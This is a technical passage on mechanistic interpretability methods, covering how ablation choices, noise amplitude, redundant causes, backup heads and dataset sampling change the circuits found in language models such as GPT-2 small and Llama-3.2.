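### How much noise to add

The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little to restore. Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the coefficient of variation of their pairwise Jaccard overlap peaked at about 0.2.

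The peak means that some pairs of circuits were much more alike than others at that amplitude, relative to the average overlap. The overlap was not necessarily lowest there. The variation may arise because noise of this size destroys the relevant information on some draws but not on others. The scoring method may also contribute, because gradient-based estimates can become less accurate as the corrupted activation moves further from the clean one.

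Méloux and colleagues argue that the amplitude of the change to the input affects what the analysis measures, because the components that carry the effect of a small change may differ from those that carry the effect of a large one. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers can also replace an activation without writing a corrupted sentence at all. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. (Some authors use "resample ablation" for patching from a paired corrupted sentence too.)

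These methods remove different information. Zero ablation removes everything the component passes on, and zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same throughout the dataset. The average over IOI sentences still indicates that a name comes next, whereas an average over general web text would not. Patching from a paired sentence keeps even more, because it preserves everything that sentence shares with the clean one. This may explain why mean ablation led to more complete circuits than activation patching in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which therefore uses mean ablation. Activation patching made good scores easier to reach, but the research team found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

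Méloux and colleagues compared mean ablation with patching from a paired sentence in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. On the greater-than task, mean ablation gave a circuit of 28 edges and patching gave one of 16. Their overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. On subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 24 and 25 edges and differed by only one.

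Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm the model. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, for example by indicating to later heads that the answer is another name, or by combining signals in a way that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

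a* = arg min_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's ordinary output on input X, M_A(X, a) is its output when component A is fixed at the value a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

The constant a* gives the lowest expected loss of any constant, and no method whose replacement value is independent of the input can do better. If a method draws its value at random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses those values would give as constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from a*. This applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random input. It doesn't apply to patching from a paired sentence, because that sentence depends on the clean one and can carry information about it.

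Li and Janson used different methods to ablate each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, and measured the resulting loss. The table compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking obtained by patching from a paired sentence. It also gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method.

| Method | Rank correlation with paired patching | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) |
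|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling from a random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal ablation | 0.907 | 100% |
| Patching from a paired sentence | 1 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson attribute the excess loss under the other methods to spoofing. This is reasonable for resampling, which inserts another sentence's names. Under zero ablation, though, some of the excess probably arises because zeroing also removes information that every IOI sentence shares, such as the fact that a name comes next. An optimal constant can preserve this information, so optimal ablation is a poor tool for finding the components that supply it.

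The choice of ablation also affects how close a published circuit seems to the best one of its size. When Li and Janson used optimal ablation for the edges outside the circuit, the best circuit they found at the size of the hand-made IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one. With the other ablation methods, they found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made one and losses 84 to 85% lower.

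### Retesting published circuits

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that go into a faithfulness test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions at which to ablate;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
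- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues got the score of 87% for their IOI circuit by replacing whole heads with averages at particular token positions. But they had described the circuit in terms of edges, so Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating the edges outside it at the same positions. The median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

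They found similar problems with two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When they ablated the edges outside this circuit, it did much better with averages than with values from single prompts. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the model Pythia-2.8B. With values from single prompts, its accuracy was 0%, although random guessing would give 33%. Each of those prompts named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas averages only remove the information about the sport. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact rather than describe the full circuit.

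### Whether a set of prompts has a correct circuit

Low scores alone could mean that the published circuits are wrong. Miller and colleagues make the more radical claim that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until the researcher chooses an ablation and an output measure. For the ablation, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A circuit for a task is a smallest set of edges that preserves the behaviour when the researcher ablates all the others.
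2. Ablated edges still pass on some information, and how much depends on the replacement value.
3. A circuit does not need edges to supply information that the ablated edges still pass on.
4. The smallest sufficient set of edges can therefore differ from one ablation to another.
5. The prompts do not determine which ablation to use.
6. So the prompts alone do not determine a correct circuit.

Evidence for step 4 comes from a model whose workings are completely known. A tool called Tracr converts a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program for this model computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to read the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every input of the same length, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit works without the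 edge. The circuit does need the edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on such models. It used zero ablation to identify the supposedly correct circuits, but the methods themselves used resampling, and none of them fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues used resampling to identify the correct circuits instead, and adapted two of the methods to work with edges. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

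The argument is sound if the definition of a circuit in step 1 is correct. But the program specifies what every edge in the Tracr model does, so we know how the model works. The two ablations differ only in whether reading positions counts as part of the task. This leaves undefined only which part of the mechanism to call the circuit.

### Which disagreements remain

One reply is that each corruption or ablation asks a clear question, and each question has its own right answer. Miller and colleagues largely agree. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that decision for granted. (The average would have to come from IOI sentences.)

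The reply settles the disagreement over the Tracr edge. It also explains why the two lists of IOI heads differ, since one corruption changes which name recurs and the other changes which names are available to copy. The same reply explains the sports result, because removing the right answer is different from supplying a wrong one. In all three cases, a researcher can identify beforehand what information the replacement removes and predict how the result will change.

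The idea that different corrupted inputs test different things does not explain why restoring the S-Inhibition heads fails after noise. It also does little to explain the effect of noise amplitude, unless the researcher can say what an amplitude of 0.2 tests that 0.5 does not. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rises steadily with the number of sentences averaged for mean ablation. Changing that number does not change what is being tested, so the differences must come at least partly from sampling noise.

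*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using replacement values from corrupted prompts, then tested them with mean ablation. On the Python documentation task, the accuracy of a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while a circuit with the same number of edges in Llama-3.2-1B kept an accuracy of 0.92. The type of ablation changed in the same way for both circuits, so that change cannot by itself explain why only one failed. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the type of ablation as the number of ablated edges grows.

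Some findings hold under every ablation researchers have tried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating a small group of heads reduced accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, mean values or values from a matched prompt.

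Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, select heads by scoring each set on how much of an effect disappears when they zero the heads, and on how well replacing the heads' values with averages from the opposite condition reproduces the effect. In their experiments, the counts of two symbols in a prompt shift a model's preference between two answer words. When one symbol always came first, a single head in Pythia-410M accounted for 91% of the effect by removal and 97% by replacement. When they reversed the order, the best twelve heads their search found reached only 66% and 76%.

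## Redundant causes and graphs of dependence

A component can respond differently to the clean and corrupted inputs, help produce the answer, and still have a per-input effect of zero, because another component would have produced the same answer in its absence. Philosophers of causation have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their definitions apply to neural networks with little change.

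### Dependence on a starting input

An output counterfactually depends on a variable if changing that variable alone would change the output. A dependency graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first alone changes the second. Both definitions require a starting input, since a variable can only change from the value it already has.

Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and that

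Y = (A and B) or C

so that Y is 1 if A and B are both 1, and also whenever C is 1. The table goes through all eight inputs and gives the value of Y after each single change.

| A, B, C | Y | Y after changing A | Y after changing B | Y after changing C | Y depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
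| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |

The arrows into Y differ between rows, even though the formula is the same. At 110, Y depends on A and B. At 000 it depends on C, and at 111 it does not depend on any single variable. Y depends on C at six of the eight inputs, on A at two and on B at two.

These counts give all eight inputs equal weight, which a real dataset may not do. If A and B are always 1 in the dataset, only 110 and 111 occur, and C has zero effect on both. A researcher could conclude that C has no connection to Y, although it is part of the formula. A researcher could make the same mistake about an attention head if every sentence in the dataset gives the model another way to reach the answer.

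A network's wiring is the same for every input and determines which components could affect which others. A dependency graph describes what would happen after a single change, starting from one particular input, so it can lack an arrow where the network has a connection.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without allowing for two of its known problems. The first is that the theory misses causes when each is sufficient on its own. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this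 overdetermination, and it occurs at 111 in the table.

In a network, either of two neurons might be enough to drive a third close to its maximum activation. Suppose the third neuron's activation is 0.02 when both are off, 0.98 when one is on and 1.00 when both are on. When both are on, removing either one lowers the activation by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. Mueller adds that a narrow dataset can make components look redundant when they have different functions. One component might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might make the names of countries more likely. The two components are hard to tell apart if every question in the dataset contains both kinds of term, but questions containing only one kind would distinguish them.

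The other problem is that dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder creates the danger but also prompts the hiker to avoid it, so its two effects on survival cancel.

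Something similar probably happens in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7, which lowers the logit of a word when earlier components predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. So "war" depends on the suppression, which depends on the earlier prediction of "love". But removing that prediction should hardly reduce the probability of "war", because there would then be nothing to suppress.

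An arrow from one head to a second, and another from the second head to the output, therefore do not establish that the first head affects the output. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which that conclusion does follow. It follows, for example, if every path from the first variable to the last goes through the middle one and the first variable can give the middle one any of its possible values. The boulder example fails the first condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Heads and neurons will usually fail it too, because a signal can reach a later layer by many routes.

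Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if the middle variable were the whole residual stream, since all information passes through it. This satisfies the requirement about paths, but not the one about values. A head may change one part of the residual stream while a later component uses a different part, and then the later component does not depend on the head.

Mueller advises treating each arrow as a claim about only the two components it connects, and keeping some components that have little effect on the output. For example, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrow led into that feature. Mueller used the feature's own activation as the output measure and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers,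 those in layer 1 to series of numbers, and those in layer 2 to increasing series. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the dataset more than the way the model counts.

### Testing against a different background

David Lewis gave the modern definition of counterfactual dependence in 1973. He counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the effect, even if the effect does not depend on it directly. This makes causation transitive by definition, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. The definition does not help with the simultaneous rocks, where there is no dependence to start a chain. Philosophers have since tested such definitions on neuron diagrams, which are small drawings of units that excite or inhibit one another (*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*,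 2025).

Later accounts look for dependence after changing or fixing some of the background. James Woodward (2003) counts one variable as a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while the remaining variables are held fixed at some values. By this standard C is a cause of Y, because Y changes with C whenever A and B are not both 1. This claim is about the system in general, so it holds whichever input a researcher starts from.

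Christopher Hitchcock (2001) and Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) were concerned with actual causation, meaning what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Hitchcock examines one causal route at a time and fixes the variables that lie off it. Halpern later modified the definition he had developed with Pearl. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use the modified version, in which a set of variables X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

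1. X had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that changing X while keeping W at its actual values would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Suppose now that Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the breaking does not depend on her throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore an actual cause, and Billy's is not. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause prevents a second from operating.

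Keeping variables at their actual values does not make any single variable a cause at 111, because those values keep Y at 1. Under the modified definition, the causes there are the pair A and C and the pair B and C. The original definition also allowed some background variables to take values they did not actually have. Setting C to 0 gives 110, where A and B each matter, and setting A to 0 gives 011, where C matters, so all three variables are causes on their own. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists, either of whom could have started the fire alone, and calls each an actual cause of it. That follows from the original definition, but under the modified one the cause is the pair, and each arsonist is only part of it.

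These definitions suggest two experiments on a network. If a researcher suspects that a later component compensates when an earlier one fails, they can freeze the later one at its normal activation and then remove the earlier one. If two components seem to do the same work at the same time, the researcher can remove one and then test the other. Both experiments require some idea of which component to freeze or remove. If any background is allowed, almost every connection in a network will matter under some setting of the other components, so the researcher may learn little about how the model processed the original input.

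### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known redundancy in a language model is in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover heads at once and expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search on the damaged model, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. Before the removal, four of these closely resembled Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

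McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word when all other layers stay as they were. The total effect is the change in that logit when later layers can change in response. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before.

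The direct effect predicted how much later layers compensated, most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, all forms of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

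The 70% figure overstates true redundancy. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No component has taken over the head's function, even though the model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage. McGrath and colleagues call the subtraction erasure, and at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLP blocks that stopped erasing. In the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally lower the right answer's logit and do so less once the Name Movers are removed, which is a different mechanism from that of the backup heads.

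In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found another source of apparent repair in the normalisation step before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger than before, even if their outputs haven't changed. By a rough estimate, this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

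Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes a model did better without the head. The neurons that compensated also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

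They also observed the Backup Name Movers copying names on other text while the rest of the model was intact. So these heads are backups only on IOI sentences, and a dependency graph for other inputs could include arrows from them to the output.

Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, and claims that removing single components would reveal the preempting cause but miss its backup. But if the backup were perfect, this method would miss both, since removing the first cause would not change the output. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers because path patching measured their direct effects while the other heads stayed fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an ordinary patch would often work too, because a component whose loss is 70% repaired still has 30% of its effect. That would reveal a head with a large effect, but a weaker one could fall below the cutoff.

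It is less clear whether language models contain simultaneous overdetermination, in which two components are both active and each would be enough alone. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case and thought the effects of similar components usually add up, which would make each detectable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks. The disagreement is partly about words, because that paper treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing. A network that can lose many components without much harm is redundant in the broad sense, but this does not show that any two components are each sufficient on a given input.

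### Graphs that pool many inputs

Some researchers combine results from many inputs into one graph. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024), do this for image classifiers, with a separate graph for each class of image. They work backwards from the output:

1. For a class such as the digit 3, they take one node in the last hidden layer and set the weights of its connections to that output to zero. They leave all other weights unchanged.
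2. They record how much the output for the class changes on each image of that class.
3. They use a t-test, with a threshold of 0.05, to decide whether the average change differs from zero. If removing the connections lowers the output significantly, they call the node critical. If it raises the output significantly, they call the node harmful.
4. They move back one layer and repeat the test for each node there, cutting all its connections to the critical nodes at once.

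An arrow in such a graph means that cutting a node's connections changes the output on average over these images. The node may matter on only some of them, and a node that helps on half the images and does equal harm on the rest would not appear. Some arrows may also be due to chance. One of the networks has a layer of 84 nodes, and if none had a real average effect, about four would still pass the test unless the threshold were corrected for the number of tests. The method removes one node at a time, so it can miss nodes that substitute for each other.

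Ahmad and colleagues tested the stability of their graphs in 1,000 runs, and 98 to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. However, the runs differed in how strongly they weakened the connections, so they do not show that other images of the same class would give the same graph. Ahmad and colleagues got better evidence by removing many critical nodes together and measuring accuracy on separate test images. Removing fewer than 20% of the critical nodes drastically reduced accuracy on the class, and even half of the critical nodes made up at most 3.8% of the network's neurons on average. This supports the claim that the nodes matter as a group, but the graph may still leave out other nodes that matter.

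TRACER, a method described in *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024), replaces parts of one input with a neutral value and records how the activations of every layer respond. It merges neighbouring layers with very similar activations into a single node, and connects two nodes if they are next to each other or contain similar layers. In one example, where the image classifier AlexNet processes a handwritten digit, TRACER reduces eight sets of activations to a chain of four nodes. Each input has its own graph, and Diallo, Belle and Patras combine these results into an overall account of the model.

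TRACER intervenes on the input, not on the layers, and draws an arrow between neighbouring groups of layers whatever the interventions show. Its arrows are therefore not counterfactual dependences between internal components. Similar activations in two layers are evidence that one layer adds little, and Diallo and colleagues used this to design smaller networks. The smallest took up 0.27 MB instead of 46.8 MB and classified handwritten digits with 99.48% accuracy, compared with 99.64% for the original. This shows that the task does not need a network as large as AlexNet, but not which parts of AlexNet a particular answer depended on.

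The table of eight inputs illustrates a more general limit of pooled graphs. If a researcher draws an arrow from each variable that Y depends on for at least one input, the pooled graph has arrows from A, B and C, although Y does not depend on all three for any single input. If the researcher keeps only the arrows that hold for at least half of the inputs, only the arrow from C remains, and the graph is wrong for 110.

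Chains are even less reliable after pooling. A component M might pass on a signal from A only when a switch is on, while the output responds to M only when the switch is off. If the switch is on for some inputs and off for others, the pooled graph contains a path from A through M to the output, although changing A does not change the output on any input. A researcher can detect this by checking both arrows on each input before pooling, because they never hold together. The same check would miss the failure in the boulder example, where both arrows hold on the same occasion.

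### Intervening on several components at once

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to change several components together. From 111, changing A and C together turns Y to 0, and so does changing B and C. Testing every combination would find all such sets, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 sets of any size. Its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs.

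Searching for actual causes is harder still, because each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or respond freely to the change. With 28 variables, these three options give 3^28 cases, or about 2.3 × 10^13. Strobel and colleagues made a search of that size possible by calculating bounds on the output for whole groups of cases and discarding any group that could not contain a cause. With 30 variables, the search finished within its three-minute limit in only about two thirds of the trials. The variables were yes-or-no features of the input to small networks, so the method is far from handling the components of a language model. But 68.7% of the predictions had more than one minimal cause, which suggests that a method returning only one explanation will often miss others.

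Another option that takes less computation is to remove the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did with the Name Movers. This takes one more pass over the heads, but it works only if the first search finds something to remove. Mueller also suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set being removed and always chooses the one with the largest effect. At 111, no single change affects Y, so the search has no basis for its first choice. In language models, backups rarely compensate in full, so removing one component usually has some effect that can guide the search.

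In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid testing most combinations by searching for a circuit twice, once with noising and once with denoising. If an edge is found only with noising, they infer that the receiving component needs several inputs together, as in an AND gate. If it is found only with denoising, they infer that any one of several inputs is enough, as in an OR gate. Edges found both ways contribute additively. The two searches need comparable cutoffs, because otherwise an additive edge can look like part of a gate.

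Combining noising and denoising can still miss causes when one gate feeds another. Suppose Y = (A AND B) OR C, with 111 as the clean input and 000 as the corrupted one. Noising any single variable leaves Y at 1. Denoising C restores Y, but denoising A or B alone does not, because the AND gate requires both, so the two searches together find only C. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that each gate connects directly to the output, but here the AND gate feeds an OR gate. Finding A and B requires removing C first or restoring A and B together.

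Researchers can also test a finished circuit for missing causes. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. If the circuit is complete, the two should stay close whichever heads are removed. They stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the problem, because a simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the published circuit did.

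A joint test can also treat the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its background. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* does this in a toy network, patching both parts in both directions. Several candidate circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only the tests of the background narrowed these to a single set of nodes, and circuits with those nodes but different edges still tied. In the Boolean example, such a test shows that the circuit containing only C is incomplete. If C is 0 and the background keeps its clean values, Y is still 1, so another cause must lie outside the circuit.

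Like other interventions, removing components can put a model into an unnatural state, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some of the compensation may be a side effect of this. A head that becomes active only after three others are removed resembles Billy's rock when Suzy's arrives first. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the head did not cause the model's answer on that sentence, although it helps to explain why the model tends to keep working when components are removed.

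More varied inputs can sometimes achieve the same result without this risk. The input 110 reveals the roles of A and B without a joint intervention, because C is already 0. For a language model, the equivalent is a sentence on which one of two redundant components is naturally inactive. If the two are active together on every sentence a researcher can find, only a joint intervention can separate them.

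## Averaging over a dataset

Circuit discovery aims to explain a behaviour in general, so researchers average the per-input effects over many pairs of sentences. Let D be the distribution of clean and corrupted pairs that represents the behaviour, such as all the IOI sentences a set of templates can produce. Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery as an attempt to estimate the mean effect of each edge e over this distribution:

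μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)], where the pair (x, x_corr) comes from D

Researchers cannot run a model on every pair in D, so they average over the n pairs in their discovery set. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of σ across pairs, the average over n independent pairs typically differs from μ_e by about σ/√n, the standard error. With σ = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05. That is small compared with a mean effect of 0.5, but the circuit depends on how the edges' averages rank, and a small error can change the ranking.

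### How ranking amplifies small errors

Suppose that edge A has a true mean effect of 0.50 and edge B has one of 0.49. Both effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs and vary independently, and the dataset contains 100 inputs. Each average has a standard error of 0.05, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. The true difference of 0.01 is only 0.14 standard errors, so B ranks above A in about 44% of such datasets. If the cutoff falls between the two edges, the circuit then contains B instead of A. Reducing this rate to 5% would take about 13,500 inputs.

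In practice the effects of different edges are often correlated, because a sentence that produces a strong response raises many of them at once. This makes swaps less common, but even with a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, the swap rate is still about 33%.

Swapping A for B hardly changes how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but it can lower the Jaccard overlap a lot. If two circuits have n edges each and differ in k of them, their overlap is (n − k)/(n + k). Replacing one edge gives an overlap of 0.98 for circuits of 100 edges, 0.75 for circuits of 7 and 0.5 for circuits of 3.

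The selection procedure can increase the difference. The greedy search that Hanna and colleagues introduced starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. If a small error keeps one component out, every edge into that component stays out, however high its score.

### What the mean leaves out

An edge whose effect is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest ranks at the bottom, because its mean effect is zero. Averaging absolute values would keep the edge, but estimation errors would then no longer cancel, so an edge with no real effect would get a positive score.

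The median is another option. Suppose one edge has an effect of 5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, while a second has an effect of 0.4 on all of them. The first edge ranks higher by mean (0.5 against 0.4) but lower by median (0 against 0.4). The median protects the ranking from a few extreme inputs, but it also discards any edge that the model uses on only a minority of inputs. The median doesn't help with the edge whose effects are 1 and −1, because the usual median of those values is also zero.

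The mean also gives some inputs more weight than others. Wu and colleagues point out that averaging the scores from gradient-based methods amounts to explaining the total behaviour over the dataset, so sentences on which the model responds strongly count for more. Dividing each sentence's scores by the size of its behaviour, Q, would remove this imbalance but bring back the problem of denominators close to zero.

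### Circuits from resampled data

A bootstrap dataset is a random sample from the original dataset, usually of the same size, in which some items appear several times and others not at all. Comparing results across many such datasets shows how much they depend on the particular sample. Méloux and colleagues made 100 of them, ran the whole EAP-IG procedure on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. In separate experiments they generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the three standard tasks. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

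| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
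| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

The average for paraphrases excludes subject-verb agreement because its prompts were too simple to rephrase. For the five task-model combinations with all three figures, the average overlap is 0.43 under bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

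Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes the specific edges, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. The figures do not clearly support this. A new dataset also contains sampling noise, so if it is as large as the bootstrap datasets, it should not give more stable circuits. The experiments must have differed in some other way. On IOI, for example, Llama's average circuit error was 0.66 under bootstrap but 0.15 with new datasets. The new datasets may have been larger or easier, and either could explain the higher overlap.

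### Circuits from other settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table shows seven settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the number of edges in each resulting circuit, and each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of all seven. EAP-IG (inputs) is the standard version, EAP-IG (activations) blends activations instead of input vectors, and the clean-corrupted method averages only the slopes at the clean and corrupted inputs. Adding up the scores gives the same ranking as averaging them.

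| Scoring method, aggregation, replacement value | Greater-than: edges, overlap | IOI: edges, overlap | Agreement: edges, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, paired sentence | 23, 0.417 | 3, 0.286 | 18, 0.536 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, paired sentence | 17, 0.098 | 12, 0.125 | 24, 0.531 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, paired sentence | 10, 0.086 | 6, 1.000 | 21, 0.840 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28, 1.000 | 7, 0.182 | 24, 0.960 |
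| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean at each position | 33, 0.298 | 6, 1.000 | 22, 0.808 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, paired sentence | 16, 0.571 | 7, 0.182 | 25, 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, paired sentence | 16, 0.419 | 9, 0.071 | 16, 0.577 |

At the lowest overlap, 0.071, a circuit of nine edges and one of six share only one edge. Replacing the sum with the median had a large effect in this model. On IOI, with the scoring method and replacement value unchanged, the two circuits had seven and six edges and shared only two. On the greater-than task, they shared at most three. But in GPT-2 small, the sum and the median gave the same 20 edges on IOI.

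Some edges do recur when the method changes. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task and obtained 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The edge from the layer-10 MLP to the logits appeared in 91.5% of these circuits, and the edge from the layer-9 MLP to the layer-10 MLP appeared in 89.1%. Both MLPs also belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand for this task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that weights important edges more heavily might reveal a stable core.

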